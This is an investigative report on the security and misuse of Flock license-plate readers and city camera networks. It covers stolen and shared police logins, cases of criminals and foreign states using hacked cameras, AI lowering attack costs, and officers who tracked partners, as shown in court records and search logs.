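A company's report that it found no evidence of access means little if it kept no access records, because it would find nothing whether or not someone got in. If its records are complete, finding nothing unusual is good evidence that nobody did. Flock didn't mention any records in its statement on the Condors. In a March post about all the recent reports of breaches and flaws, Castaldo made a similar but broader claim that there was "no evidence of risk to customer data or systems."

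The copying of the map of customers' devices is a reason for some caution about such claims, because Flock saw no sign of that access for about ten months. Van Pelt said, "Flock missed it." Either the company had records of the access and didn't spot it, or it had no records and learned of the theft from the published map.

The theft of the Flock camera and the Verkada and Perceptics breaches became public because hackers wanted attention or stolen files turned up online. A stalker who found the Condor feeds would keep quiet, but that does not mean one found them. The 60 cameras were a tiny share of Flock's network, and most people would not have known that they were open. Very few strangers may have watched, but nobody has published a way to check.

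### Stolen passwords

A stolen police login is more useful to a stalker than an open camera that shows one stretch of path, because the login opens the same search page that detectives use, often with access to the national pool. Senator Wyden and Representative Krishnamoorthi told the FTC in a letter dated November 3, 2025, that thieves had stolen the passwords of at least 35 Flock customer accounts. Congressional staff had found the accounts in data from Hudson Rock, a security company that tracks passwords stolen by malware. Such malware copies the passwords saved on an infected computer, so a department can lose a login without any flaw in Flock's system.

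Jordan gave the lawmakers a screenshot from a Russian-language crime forum on which someone appeared to be selling Flock accounts. The screenshot doesn't prove that the seller had working logins or that anyone bought them. *Flock Logins Exposed In Malware Infections* better supports the general claim that Flock logins have been stolen, because 404 Media's reporters themselves found several government users' logins in malware data.

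The 35 accounts had their passwords stolen, but they weren't necessarily hijacked, as some press reports suggested, including Smalley's *Lawmakers ask FTC to probe Flock Safety's cybersecurity practices*. The owners may have changed their passwords, or MFA may have stopped the thieves. The letter also doesn't say how many of the accounts belonged to police and how many to private customers, who cannot search police data. The true number may be higher, because Hudson Rock can count only the infections it knows about, which is why the lawmakers wrote "at least". Police computers are vulnerable too. More than 125 law enforcement agencies reported a data breach or cyberattack between 2012 and 2020, according to research by former EFF intern Madison Vialpando, cited by EFF.

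Whether a stolen password worked depended largely on multi-factor authentication (MFA), which was still optional. Dan Haley, Flock's chief legal officer, responded that the company had turned MFA on by default and that 97% of law enforcement users had it, according to SC Media's *FTC sought to probe Flock Safety's cybersecurity protections*. At that rate, most stolen police passwords would have been useless on their own. But if the other 3% were representative of all 140,000 active Flock users, about 4,200 accounts would lack MFA. A thief would need only one such account to reach the national pool, provided that the agency behind it had joined.

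The 97% may also include some accounts that don't require a second proof of identity. In a fact sheet for local officials, Flock Safety wrote that the vast majority of its police customers use "either MFA or SSO". SSO, or single sign-on, lets employees enter many programs with one work login, and some employers don't ask for a second proof of identity at that login. Flock hasn't said whether Haley's figure counts accounts that use SSO without one.

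The fact sheet dates the new default to November 2024. In the months after, at least two police departments still had accounts without MFA, and in both, federal agents were using a local detective's password.

### Borrowed logins

In late January 2025, a federal Drug Enforcement Administration agent used the Flock account of a detective in Palos Heights, a small city outside Chicago. The agent used it to look for someone suspected of an "immigration violation", a purpose that Illinois law forbids. The news site Unraveled Press obtained group chats about the search through a records request, and 404 Media's *Feds Used Local Cop's Password to Do Immigration Surveillance With Flock Cameras* added details.

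According to the records, the agent made the search without the detective's knowledge, but no one had stolen the detective's password. He belonged to a DEA task force and confirmed that its members commonly used his login for Flock searches, so he evidently knew that others had his password. In a memo that July, the deputy chief admitted that the department had turned on MFA only after a 404 Media reporter noticed the sharing. The department has also changed the password.

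In a second, larger case, a city detective on another DEA task force, in Louisville, Kentucky, had given his login to an agent for drug cases they were working on together. In February and March 2025 the agent used it for immigration searches. The account's log from those months lists "Immigration" as the reason for 27 searches and "ERO", the abbreviation for the deportation branch of Immigration and Customs Enforcement, for 123, according to WKMS's *A DEA agent used Louisville's Flock camera database for immigration searches* (2025). Shortly afterwards federal officials announced the arrest of 81 immigrants in an operation coordinated from Louisville. No published record connects the searches to any of the arrests, though the timing suggests a link.

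The DEA did not dispute the findings but said the agent had not known that the city's rules prohibited such searches. Louisville's police department disciplined the detective for sharing his password and a lieutenant for giving him bad guidance. It also demoted an assistant chief who had disobeyed orders and withheld information from the chief. In a letter to Flock in October 2025, Senator Ron Wyden's office wrote that local police had shared passwords with federal agents "in several cases", and that the agents had used them for immigration searches.

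These cases left a better record than the open cameras did. The log shows how many searches the agent made in Louisville, when, and for what stated reason, and is wrong only about who made them. Neither department discovered the problem by reading its own log. Reporters discovered it from the logs, months later in Louisville's case, and could do so because the agent had typed a truthful reason. A borrower who lies about the reason is much harder to find, so logins have probably been borrowed in more cases than are known.

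Louisville now requires a second proof of identity at login and a crime code for every search, and has asked Flock to block searches related to immigration. The police department says the code will ensure that each search is connected to a criminal investigation, but the code names a type of crime, not a particular case, so an agent could simply enter the one for drug offenses. The login rule will probably help more. The detective's lawyer said that his client "never knowingly approved" the use of his password for immigration enforcement. The rule would have made the detective approve the agent's computer, but it wouldn't have shown him the searches.

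## Cases in which criminals and foreign states used other people's cameras

The American cases offer little evidence of what, if anything, outsiders did with open feeds and stolen passwords. The evidence is more definite from Mexico, Russia, South Korea and two wars, where criminals and foreign governments used other people's cameras, in some cases to find people they wanted to kill. Most of the accounts come from police, security services and anonymous officials, who seldom publish their proof.

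### A cartel's hacker in Mexico City

In 2018, while the FBI was working on the case against Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán, the longtime leader of Mexico's Sinaloa cartel, someone connected to the cartel contacted an FBI agent. This person said the cartel had hired a hacker who offered services for breaking into phones and other devices. The hacker had watched people going in and out of the US embassy in Mexico City and picked out those who might interest the cartel, including an FBI official posted there. The hacker then used the official's phone number to obtain a record of calls and the phone's location.

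According to the FBI, the hacker then used Mexico City's cameras to follow the official around the city and identify the people the official met. The agent on the case said the cartel used this information to intimidate and, in some instances, kill potential sources and cooperating witnesses.

The US Justice Department's inspector general, who oversees the FBI, made the story public in June 2025 in the *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Efforts to Mitigate the Effects* (2025). The audit examined how well the FBI protects its staff and investigations from surveillance. The FBI supplied the case as an example, so the inspector general was relaying the FBI's account, part of which came from an informant.

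The public version is heavily redacted. It gives no information on how the hacker got into the cameras, whether the system used AI, or how many people died, and the appendix entry on camera images is blank. The audit's two accounts of the case also differ slightly. According to the main text, the cartel killed people "in some instances", but the appendix says it used the information to "intimidate and/or kill", which could be true even if nobody died.

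Even so, this is the best-documented case of criminals using a city's cameras to hunt people, and the FBI had little reason to invent such an embarrassing failure. The phone probably mattered as much as the cameras, because its location would have shown the hacker roughly where to look. A patient person could then have watched a nearby camera to see who was with the official, without using AI.

### Face searches for sale in Moscow

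In 2019 Andrey Kaganskikh, a reporter for the news site MBKh Media, found that police and government officials were selling access to the center that stores video from Moscow's cameras. For a few thousand rubles, a buyer could get a link to one camera's live picture and its last five days of footage, according to Meduza's *As Moscow's facial recognition system activates, journalists find access to it for* (2019). A login for every camera in the city cost 30,000 rubles ($471).

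The sellers also offered face searches, which the city's AI carried out. Kaganskikh sent a photograph of himself and received 238 pictures, each with a date, time and address. The Moscow Times (2019) reported that none of them showed him, because the software had mistaken other men, and some women, for him. A stalker using these results would have learned nothing about Kaganskikh but might have gone after one of the strangers.

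The next year Anna Kuznetsova, a 20-year-old volunteer for the digital rights group Roskomsvoboda, answered an advertisement for the same service. She paid 16,000 rubles, then about $200, and sent a picture of herself, according to The Star's *Face for sale* (2020). Roskomsvoboda documented at least seven cases that year in which someone offered Moscow residents' data for sale. It also found that police officers received footage through online links they could easily pass on, according to Human Rights Watch's *Russia Expands Facial Recognition Despite Privacy Concerns* (2020).

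After Kuznetsova's case became public, the authorities investigated two police officers for abuse of office and violation of privacy. The city's technology department told the journalist Umberto Bacchi that reports of illegal access were rare and that it sent them for investigation. Kuznetsova and Roskomsvoboda sued for damages and asked the court to halt facial recognition until there were clear rules. The trade seems to have continued despite the scandal. A 2024 study by RKS Global, an anonymous group of researchers, blamed the lack of rules for abuse of police access and for a black market in the data, according to Biometric Update's *Researchers spotlight Russia's opaque facial recognition surveillance system*.

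The reporter bought the data himself, which is unusually direct evidence that the sellers had access to it. Both test buyers ordered searches of their own faces, so their purchases don't show what happened to people whom real customers looked up. Security patches wouldn't have stopped the sales, because the sellers already had access through their jobs.

### Cameras in wartime

On January 2, 2024, Russia fired at least 99 missiles at Ukraine, killing five people and injuring 129, according to The Kyiv Independent's *SBU blocks surveillance cameras hacked by Russia to identify targets in Kyiv* (2024). Ukraine's security service, the SSU, announced that Russian intelligence had hacked two ordinary residential cameras in Kyiv and used them to prepare and adjust strikes on the city. It did not mention any AI. One camera was on the balcony of an apartment building, and the Russians changed its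 angle and streamed the view on YouTube. The other overlooked a car park. Together they showed air defenses at work and important infrastructure, but the SSU did not identify any missile that hit its target because of them.

The SSU added that it had blocked about 10,000 cameras since the full-scale invasion began. That number includes cameras that Russia could have used, whether or not it had hacked them. *Russian Military Used Hacked Cameras in Missile Strike on Capital, Alleges Ukraine*, from the camera-industry research publication IPVM, calls the Kyiv case the first known hack of cameras as part of a military strike. Israeli media have since described an earlier wartime use, in which Hamas watched army patrols through hacked cameras before its attack of October 7, 2023.

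In May 2025, agencies from 11 countries accused Russian military intelligence of a much larger effort. One of its units "likely used" private cameras near border crossings, military sites and rail stations to track aid entering Ukraine, according to *Russian GRU Targeting Western Logistics Entities and Technology Companies* (2025), by the NSA, FBI and partner agencies. The unit also watched municipal traffic cameras through legitimate public services. In a sample of more than 10,000 cameras that it targeted, 81% of the attempts were on cameras in Ukraine and most of the rest were on cameras in neighboring countries. The unit may have watched far fewer cameras than it targeted. In describing the cameras, the agencies don't mention AI or any attack that resulted from the tracking.

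Hackers got into more than 14,500 cameras, most of them in Ukraine and Russia, between June 17 and July 22, 2026, according to ThaiCERT's *Hackers Compromise More Than 14,500 Dahua Cameras in 35-Day CameraSwarm Campaign* (2026).

The reports about Israeli cameras rely mainly on Israeli officials. During the 12-day war with Iran in June 2025, Refael Franco, a former cybersecurity official, said on the radio that Iranians were trying to connect to cameras to see where their missiles had landed and improve their aim. He gave no specific evidence, according to The Record's *Israeli officials say Iran exploiting security cameras to guide missile strikes*.

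That December, Yossi Karadi, the head of Israel's National Cyber Directorate, said that Iran had hacked parking and road cameras to follow prominent Israelis, with the aim of harming them (The Jerusalem Post, 2025). He also said that Iran had taken over a street camera facing the Weizmann Institute of Science just before a missile hit the building. Iran wouldn't have needed the camera to locate the institute, so it may mostly have wanted to see the damage. The security firm Check Point thinks that Iran used hacked cameras in that war to assess damage, correct its aim or both.

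When a new war began on February 28, 2026, Check Point saw a surge in attempts to break into cameras in Israel, Lebanon, Cyprus and four Gulf states, and traced the attempts to Iranian hackers. Iranian missiles were threatening most of the same countries. Check Point Research's *Interplay between Iranian Targeting of IP Cameras and Physical Warfare* (2026) suggests that a wave of camera hacking could be an early warning of strikes.

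Karadi acknowledged in March that Iran had got into some Israeli cameras, but said that its attempts to track people to harm them had failed. Israel has an interest in saying so publicly. The scale is unclear. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that hackers had reached some 50 cameras in three weeks, while CTech's *Israel thwarts Iranian cyber campaign targeting security personnel* reports 50 incidents and quotes Karadi as saying that these were "not isolated cameras" but broad attacks. If CTech is right, the number of cameras could be much higher than 50.

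Israel used the same tactic against Iran. On February 28, 2026, an Israeli air strike killed Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, at his compound in Tehran. Two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that Israel had hacked nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras years earlier. One of them said that one camera showed where the bodyguards of senior officials parked their personal cars, according to the article, which The Irish Times carried as *Years of surveillance, minutes of execution* (2026). Algorithms helped turn such details into files on the guards, with their addresses, working hours, routes to work and the officials they protected. Guards who drive to work every day are easier to follow than a head of state, and tracking them can reveal where he is.

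*Iran built a vast camera network to control dissent* (Kang and Mednick, 2026), an Associated Press report, also cites two anonymous sources, who may be the same people who spoke to the Financial Times. Both described the use of hacked cameras, but only one said that Israel had almost all of them. Better support comes from Mahmoud Nabavian, a senior member of Iran's parliament, who warned in September 2025 that "All the cameras at our intersections are in the hands of Israel." According to Iranian lawmakers and an Israeli documentary, Israel used the cameras during the June 2025 war to find and bomb a meeting of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, injuring the president.

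The cameras' contribution to Khamenei's death is harder to determine. They were one of hundreds of sources of intelligence, and the Financial Times reported that the Americans had a human informant, a firmer source than the cameras. A former Israeli security official told the AP that cameras matter because they let officers confirm a person's identity before a strike. Iran's government had installed tens of thousands of them in its capital in response to protests, to watch its opponents, and the network ended up helping its enemies spy on it.

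### South Korea's home cameras

On November 30, 2025, South Korean police announced that they had arrested four people for hacking about 120,000 cameras in homes and businesses, according to Financial News' *120,000 Home and Business IP Cameras Hacked* (2025). Police didn't believe that the four had worked together. *120,000 private cameras hacked, used to record sexual content* (Yoon, 2025) reports that two of them, who hacked 63,000 and 70,000 cameras, allegedly recorded hundreds of sexual videos and sold them to the operators of foreign websites.

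Of the other two suspects, one hacked 15,000 cameras and the other hacked 136. The four figures add up to about 148,000, so some cameras were probably hacked by more than one suspect. The reports don't mention AI, and the suspects wouldn't have needed it to find victims, since they were looking for anyone undressed rather than a particular person.

The two sellers made 35 million and 18 million won, about $36,000 in total, or roughly 27 cents for each camera they hacked. That is too little to justify even a few minutes' work per camera, so each break-in must have taken almost no effort.

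An IT security expert hacked the home control panels of some 400,000 households in 2021 and tried to sell videos of the residents' private lives. A South Korean court sentenced him to four years in prison, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Security Expert Who Invaded Privacy of 400,000 Households Sentenced to 4 Years*.

### How AI changes the cost of an attack

An attacker has to get into the cameras and then find something useful in the pictures. Getting in was already easy. Paul Marrapese, a security engineer who has warned about insecure cameras since 2019, told the AP that a 2026 scan had found nearly three million unprotected feeds worldwide.

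AI is making break-ins cheaper still. On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not of a new kind. It also said good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen.

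The security firm VulnCheck found that more than 100,000 software flaws had entered the public record in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, while the share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). At that share, attackers exploit about 1,400 of the new flaws, roughly twice as many as in 2025. Attackers evidently have no use for most of the others or haven't got to them yet.

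The percentage also counts flaws rather than victims, and a single flaw in a popular camera can expose thousands of homes. The Iranian hackers whom Check Point tracked were trying to use flaws that the manufacturers had already fixed, including one catalogued in 2017. That supports the British agency's advice, which helps only owners who install the fixes.

AI has probably made a bigger difference to what happens after the break-in. According to Kang and Mednick, teams of analysts used to need weeks or months to find one person in a city's video, and software can now do it in real time. In 2022, the US inspector general warned the FBI that advances in data analysis, facial recognition and hacking were making it easier than ever for criminal networks and hostile states to identify its staff.

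A plate-reader network spares an intruder even this work, because its own software has already read the plates.

### Outsiders and American plate readers

There appears to be no public case in which a criminal or a foreign government tracked a person through an American plate-reader network. Thieves have stolen Flock passwords, and hackers got into Verkada's cameras in 2021, but no evidence has emerged that either group used its access to follow someone.

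This is only weak evidence that it has never happened. The Mexico City case took seven years to become public, and then only as an example in an audit. An intruder's search would look like the officer's own in the audit log, and the victim would have no way to know about it.

There are also reasons to think such cases are rare. The mass break-ins abroad targeted ordinary cameras, many of which have weak passwords or old software. Searching Flock's national pool requires a police login and now multi-factor authentication. But Moscow's buyers got past that kind of barrier by paying someone who already had access.

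## Court and disciplinary records of officers who tracked people they knew

Court and disciplinary records describe police officers who misused their authorized access to American plate-reader networks to look up wives, former girlfriends, romantic rivals and women they had met on duty. The software worked as its makers intended, and in most cases the officers used their own logins.

The evidence for these cases is better than for break-ins by outsiders, because the audit log links each search to an account and several of the officers have admitted making the searches.

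### How many cases are known

Washington Post reporters read thousands of pages of court documents and internal police reports and interviewed seven alleged victims for a review published in August 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. They identified at least 50 law enforcement officers whom authorities had accused of or charged with using plate readers for unauthorized purposes. In 26 of the cases, investigators or prosecutors said the officer had spied on a wife, a girlfriend, an ex, an ex's new partner or a woman he wanted to meet. The true number may be higher, because in other cases authorities haven't said whom the officer was looking for.

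Officers used Flock in 46 of the 50 cases and competing products in the other four. Flock has the largest network, and its logs are the ones that activists have collected and put online, so these figures don't show that its system is easier to abuse.

By late September the Post's count had doubled to at least 100 "police department employees", according to Slashdot's *Five Police Officers Criminally Charged for Misusing Flock Cameras in Indianapolis* (2026), which quotes the newspaper. The new wording also includes civilian staff, so the two figures may not cover quite the same group.

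A longer list comes from the Institute for Justice, a civil liberties law firm that represents residents suing Norfolk, Virginia, and San Jose, California, over their cameras. The list had more than 140 examples when the firm announced it on August 12 in *Public Interest Law Firm Releases New Page Tracking License Plate Reader Abuse* (2026). It grew to 244 by late September, according to Tech Times UK's *Flock AI Scandal Explodes as Five More Cops Face Criminal Charges* (2026), and to 279 later in the fall, according to the firm's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026).

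That total counts database entries, not officers. It includes 36 entries classed as errors, such as a misread plate that led police to stop the wrong driver, and 28 classed as "other misuse", which includes agencies that shared data against state law. The stalking category has 82 entries and covers officers who tracked a romantic partner, a rival or a family member. Another 131 entries concern other personal or unspecified misuse, and two uncategorized entries also describe individual officers. Leaving out the errors and the "other misuse" gives 215 entries, nearly all about one person each. This is the best later figure to compare with the Post's 100, although it includes people whose departments have said only that they broke the rules.

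The firm keeps a separate list of romantic stalking cases. The list had 14 cases when IBTimes UK's *Police Surveillance Abuse Exposed as Officers Face Allegations* described it, and 90 by November 2026, according to the Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests*. In June, *Cops Keep Getting Arrested for Using Flock to Stalk People*, by the news site 404 Media, counted "more than a dozen" stalking cases. Tom's Hardware's *Several police officers arrested for using controversial Flock AI license plate reader* puts that report's count at 18 or more. Flock told 404 Media that it knew of 15 incidents, according to Hurd's (2026) *Cops Are Already Using License Plate Readers to Stalk People*.

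These lists overlap, so adding them together would count some cases more than once. The Institute for Justice was the first to compile some of the Post's cases, and it draws on news reports, including the Post's. The case of an officer in Orange City, Florida, is on all three lists. The lists also contain some mistakes. For example, the institute's database lists a detective in Bonner Springs, Kansas, as having used Flock, but the Post identified the system as ELSAG, and ELSAG's developer responded to the newspaper about the case.

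Of the 90 cases on the stalking list, only six appear to have ended in a guilty plea, a no-contest plea (accepting punishment without admitting guilt) or a guilty verdict. Some of the people listed face only an internal investigation, which may clear them, and others face criminal charges that they deny. The number is low partly because many of the cases surfaced in 2026, and new ones are still appearing. On December 6, 2026, DeFlock The USA's *When the Watchers Get Watched* (2026) reported charges against two officers in Southern Illinois.

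### What the officers did

In July 2024 the police chief of Braselton, a small town near Atlanta, texted his former girlfriend that he had used a "Flock camera" to find out where she was, and promised never to look again. Search logs later showed that he had looked up her plate and her teenage daughter's roughly 600 times. He searched for her car over about 13 months, often between midnight and 4 a.m., and stopped in August 2025, so he apparently continued for a year after his promise. State agents arrested him that November on charges of stalking, harassment and misuse of plate-reader data. He died in April 2026, in what officials said was a suicide, and no court ever ruled on the charges.

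A Milwaukee officer allegedly made 179 searches in about two months for a woman he was dating and her former partner. He typed "investigation" as the reason each time, according to IBTimes UK. Prosecutors charged him with attempted misconduct in public office, a misdemeanor. He resigned hours before the hearing and pleaded not guilty, according to The Marshall Project's *The Troubling Personal Side of Public Surveillance*. The department then revoked most officers' Flock access.

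The detective assigned to investigate the Milwaukee officer now faces charges himself. According to the criminal complaint, he too had used Flock to track someone, and he later admitted putting a GPS tracker on the victim's car.

In Kechi, Kansas, a police lieutenant used Flock to follow his estranged wife. One morning she drove their children to her father's house for breakfast and began getting texts demanding to know where she had taken them. He later described the restaurant where she had celebrated her birthday. He also described the children's day care center, which she had kept secret from him out of fear. The public accounts don't include the number of searches he made or the reasons he gave. He pleaded guilty to computer crime and stalking, and the court gave him 18 months of probation. He lost his job and his state police certification.

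The officer in Orange City searched for his girlfriend's plate at least 69 times in 2024, her mother's at least 24 times and her father's at least 15. The searches spanned seven months, according to the Institute for Justice. A sheriff's report says he called his girlfriend on FaceTime to show her videos of her car. The report also alleges that he once grabbed her in her apartment and reminded her that he carried a gun. When she threatened to call the police, he allegedly replied, "The police are already here." He pleaded no contest to unauthorized use of computers. In August 2026 a judge sentenced him to five years of probation and a $618 fine.

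A former sheriff's deputy in Riverside County, California, received the harshest sentence among these cases, six years in prison, in February 2026. A jury had convicted him on 10 charges, including stalking and unauthorized access to electronic data. Prosecutors said he had spent months stalking and humiliating his former fiancée, following her around town and hiding a camera in her roommate's bathroom. His use of Flock may have been a small part of this. His lawyer told the Post that the case centered on the license plate of a man who had driven the woman away from a bar, and that the deputy had acted out of concern for her. It is therefore hard to infer from his sentence what a court would impose for the searches alone.

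A few searches can do as much harm as hundreds, and a supervisor looking only for plates searched hundreds of times would miss them. An officer in Menasha, Wisconsin, is accused of making five. According to an investigator's affidavit, he used Flock to check whether his pregnant girlfriend had gone to a clinic to seek an abortion, then texted her that he had verified she hadn't. The criminal complaint says that he admitted the searches, which he had labeled "welfare" checks, and blamed desperation and lack of sleep. He has pleaded not guilty to misconduct in public office.

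Officers can also misuse hot lists, which alert them when a camera detects a listed license plate, so they don't have to search for it. A Florida deputy allegedly used a competing system called Guardian to put an actress on a watch list after meeting her while guarding the set of a television production. According to a police report and his dashcam video, he nearly caused a head-on crash while speeding to stop her.

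### The Indianapolis charges

On September 23, 2026, prosecutors charged five Indianapolis police officers with fraud and official misconduct, and one of them with stalking as well. One of the five had already resigned, and the department suspended the other four and recommended firing them. The police chief said their conduct had "crossed into criminal" territory (Parks, 2026, *Five Indianapolis police officers accused of abusing Flock license plate readers*). None of the charges had led to a conviction at the time.

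The county prosecutor, Ryan Mears, said that "A lot of this was initiated by The Washington Post," according to Slashdot. The Post had found in public data that one officer appeared to have searched for vehicles used by his wife and two close acquaintances 3,759 times in 10 months, or about 12 times a day. The department suspended an officer and found the wider misuse when it checked searches across its 301-camera system. It had not regularly audited Flock searches before then.

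The officer accused of stalking allegedly followed his ex-wife and women he had met on duty or in public. Prosecutors say he told one woman he was an FBI agent and arrived at her gym within an hour of her at least nine times in seven weeks. He met another after her car was stolen and began sending her flirtatious texts that night. The gym visits link his searches to his physical movements, a connection that a search log alone can't establish.

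Another of the five searched for his ex-wife's plate more than 1,000 times in a year under a colleague's name, so auditors who relied only on the name in the log would have blamed the colleague. The officer told investigators that the colleague had logged in on his laptop during a training exercise.

Mears said many proposed safeguards would not have prevented what these officers did, and he asked whether the system needs independent or judicial oversight.

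Some of the officers in these cases are women. One of the Indianapolis officers allegedly tracked her wife's ex-wife, and another is accused of following colleagues, including one she had dated. In Albany County, New York, prosecutors charged an investigator over more than 4,000 searches, about 3,000 of them for her ex-girlfriend's car. Still, the vast majority of the targets the Post identified were women.

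### Accounts that stayed open and searches for others

Some departments left officers' accounts active despite clear reasons to close them. According to the Institute for Justice, an officer in Akron, Ohio, could still search Flock while on leave after fatally shooting a 15-year-old boy, and again while suspended over allegations of sexual assault. In Shively, Kentucky, an officer allegedly searched for his child's mother thousands of times although she had a protective order against him. A former deputy in Oakland County, Michigan, is under investigation for allegedly using the system after leaving the sheriff's office.

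These are basic failures of access control. An employer that takes away a suspended officer's gun should also disable the officer's login, which requires no new technology.

In other cases officers allegedly searched for someone else's benefit. San Jose fired an officer who, according to Tech Times UK, had shared tracking information with a cousin accused of domestic violence. Prosecutors didn't charge him. In Charlotte, North Carolina, police arrested an officer for allegedly looking up an undercover investigator's vehicle at a drug suspect's request. If that accusation is true, a criminal suspect used an American plate-reader network against someone who posed a threat to him, without hacking anything. This is the closest American parallel to Moscow's trade in camera data, though the database entry doesn't indicate whether anyone was paid.

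### How the cases came to light

The Institute for Justice says that internal investigations uncovered only a few of its stalking cases and that most surfaced after victims went to the police. That may have been true of its early list, but it is harder to support from the current one. The institute's page makes clear what exposed the officer in 17 of the 90 cases. Victims exposed six, internal audits six, and reporters five. The page doesn't make this clear for the other 73, so these numbers can't establish which route is most common.

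Victims often have a clue that they are being tracked because the officer reveals what he knows. The officers in Braselton, Kechi, Orange City and Menasha all told the women things they could hardly have learned without watching them. A victim would have much less evidence if the officer said nothing.

Colleagues sometimes notice the misuse too. In Orange City, another officer, in his own patrol car, saw the girlfriend's vehicle on the screen and told the man to stop before he got into trouble. The man said he would, but he continued. Telling a supervisor might have helped more. In Chesterfield County, Virginia, employees reported concerns about an intelligence investigator's use of Flock, and police arrested her.

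Most recently, people have discovered this tracking through public search logs. The website Have I Been Flocked lets people check whether a plate number appears in the logs it has gathered. The Milwaukee officer was exposed after one of his alleged victims looked up a plate on the site, and the Braselton chief's former girlfriend learned there that he had searched for her hundreds of times. In Stow, Massachusetts, a woman who had changed her identity to escape an abusive officer allegedly discovered through the site that he had been looking for her.

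Local groups and reporters can also spot patterns in the same data. A group called DeFlock Joplin found that one officer in Joplin, Missouri, had run 542 searches on his wife's car and a second vehicle over 10 months, all labeled as tests. He left the department, and prosecutors later charged him. Reporters also found suspicious searches in public logs in Florida, Indiana and Michigan.

The method has large gaps because the logs are incomplete and often redacted, so an empty result doesn't mean that nobody searched. The site also depends on people knowing that it exists. According to Tom's Hardware, Flock has repeatedly tried to have it taken down. The company often cites its audit logs as proof of accountability, and spokesperson Holly Beilin told The Marshall Project that nobody can alter them afterward. That is a strength, but the logs deter only officers who expect someone to read them.

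Internal audits could in principle find misuse before a victim does, since supervisors can see every search their officers make. Such audits led to the case against an officer in Niceville, Florida, who had made 192 improper searches. He pleaded no contest to computer misuse, stalking and battery. He told the Post that "pretty much everybody" in the department used the system improperly. His chief replied that an audit had found only one offender. A published audit would settle the question, since the officer had a motive to spread the blame and the chief had one to limit it.

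### Why victims struggle to be heard

People who suspect they are being stalked normally go to the police, but in these cases the stalker may be an officer or even the chief. The Braselton chief's former girlfriend asked the Post, "who do you turn the chief of police in to?" In Creve Coeur, Illinois, the police chief and his deputy resigned after allegedly tracking the chief's ex-wife, who was seeking a protective order against him. The chief had also allegedly told other officers to track her.

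Victims also have trouble getting proof, because the police hold the log. When the Braselton chief's former girlfriend asked for a restraining order in August 2025, she told the court he was using traffic cameras to follow her. The judge called his conduct "concerning" but refused the order because the woman had no evidence of current stalking. The log that could have supported her belonged to the department he ran. The judge suggested she complain to the sheriff, whose office passed the case to state investigators. They arrested the chief three months later.

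Authorities may not act even when a woman has written proof that an officer tracked her. A woman in Leechburg, Pennsylvania, had a screenshot in which her husband, a police officer, showed her license plate in a search result and wrote, "Plate readers dont lie." She says she repeatedly warned his department and the district attorney's office, and that both dismissed her. Within days, according to a police report, he confronted her with a gun and shoved her and her four-year-old son. He disputes that account but pleaded guilty to stalking and official oppression and served about 11 months in jail.

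After a man filed a complaint against a sheriff's deputy in Waukesha County, Wisconsin, deputies there allegedly retaliated by searching for his car more than 100 times. Eva Galperin, EFF's director of cybersecurity, says an abuser doesn't have to watch all the time, because the victim only has to believe he might be watching. Some of the women began driving relatives' cars to avoid the cameras.

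Criminal law does not always protect people whom officers track. Idaho's attorney general declined to prosecute a sheriff who had searched for his wife's car several times a day, partly because the state had no separate offense of misusing license plate readers.

### How common misuse is

Flock responds that misuse is rare. It has 140,000 monthly active users, so 100 known cases would be about one user in 1,400. The 215 people in the Institute for Justice's database are equivalent to about one in 650.

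These rates cover only known cases. To estimate how many users misuse the system, we would need to know what share of those users get caught, and nobody knows that. The table shows how much the estimate depends on that share.

| Share of misusers who get caught | True rate with 100 known cases | True rate with 215 known cases |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 in 1,330 | 1 in 620 |
| 50% | 1 in 700 | 1 in 325 |
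| 5% | 1 in 70 | 1 in 33 |

Flock's description is fair at 95%, but at 5%, a department with 200 users would have about three misusers by the lower count and six by the higher one. The percentages are only illustrations, and there is no good evidence for choosing one over another.

The calculation also divides known cases from several years by 140,000, the number of people who use Flock in a single month. Many more people must have had accounts over those years, which would lower the rate. But Flock hasn't said how many of the 140,000 work for the police. If the number includes shops and homeowners' associations, the rate among police users is higher. Some of the known cases involved other companies' cameras, and some are accusations that may turn out to be false.

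David Ulevitch, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, one of Flock's main investors, made the company's argument more bluntly. He told the Post that the 40 or so Flock cases it had then found were "an infinitesimally small number" beside the hundreds of thousands of officers in the country, and called the matter "truly a nonissue". His comparison makes misuse look rarer than it is because it includes officers without Flock accounts, who have no account to misuse. He also counted only known cases, while 404 Media and the Institute for Justice both think that most misuse goes undetected. Some experts told the Post that many departments never read their logs.

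The growing lists suggest that the early counts were far too low, but they don't show how many cases remain to be found. The Post's count doubled between August and late September because more people had started looking. Misuse can't have doubled in that time, since many of the newly discovered searches were months or years old. The institute's researcher, Christopher Ingraham, attributes a cluster of cases in Georgia to Flock's new auditing tool, according to The Daily Signal's *Database Shows Abuse of License Plate Readers; Police Defend Their Use*.

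Police also misused databases long before Flock existed. A decade ago, the Associated Press found hundreds of cases in which officers had looked up partners, neighbors or journalists in confidential records. Most of those records would have given them an address or a criminal history, while a plate-reader network can also show that a woman was at the gym an hour ago.

Ulevitch also argued, more convincingly, that Flock's logs had exposed 40 officers who would otherwise have escaped discipline. An officer who follows his ex-wife in a patrol car leaves no such record, and the logs have been important evidence in many of these cases. In Indianapolis, though, the log recorded about a dozen suspicious searches a day for 10 months before reporters pointed them out.

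## What search logs show about sharing between agencies

The logs that exposed officers in Joplin and Indianapolis also record searches by outside agencies, so they are the best public evidence of which agencies use a city's cameras. Flock gives each customer two monthly reports, according to the University of Washington Center for Human Rights' *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025). The Organization Audit lists searches by the agency's own users, and the Network Audit lists searches of its cameras by everyone else.

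Both reports have the same columns. Besides the user, time, plate and stated reason, each line gives the user's agency, the period searched, any filters such as the make of car, and a case number if the officer entered one. It also gives the number of cameras and networks (each network is one customer's cameras) that the search covered. Neither report includes results, so a line in a city's log shows that an officer's search covered the city's cameras, but the car may never have been in the city.

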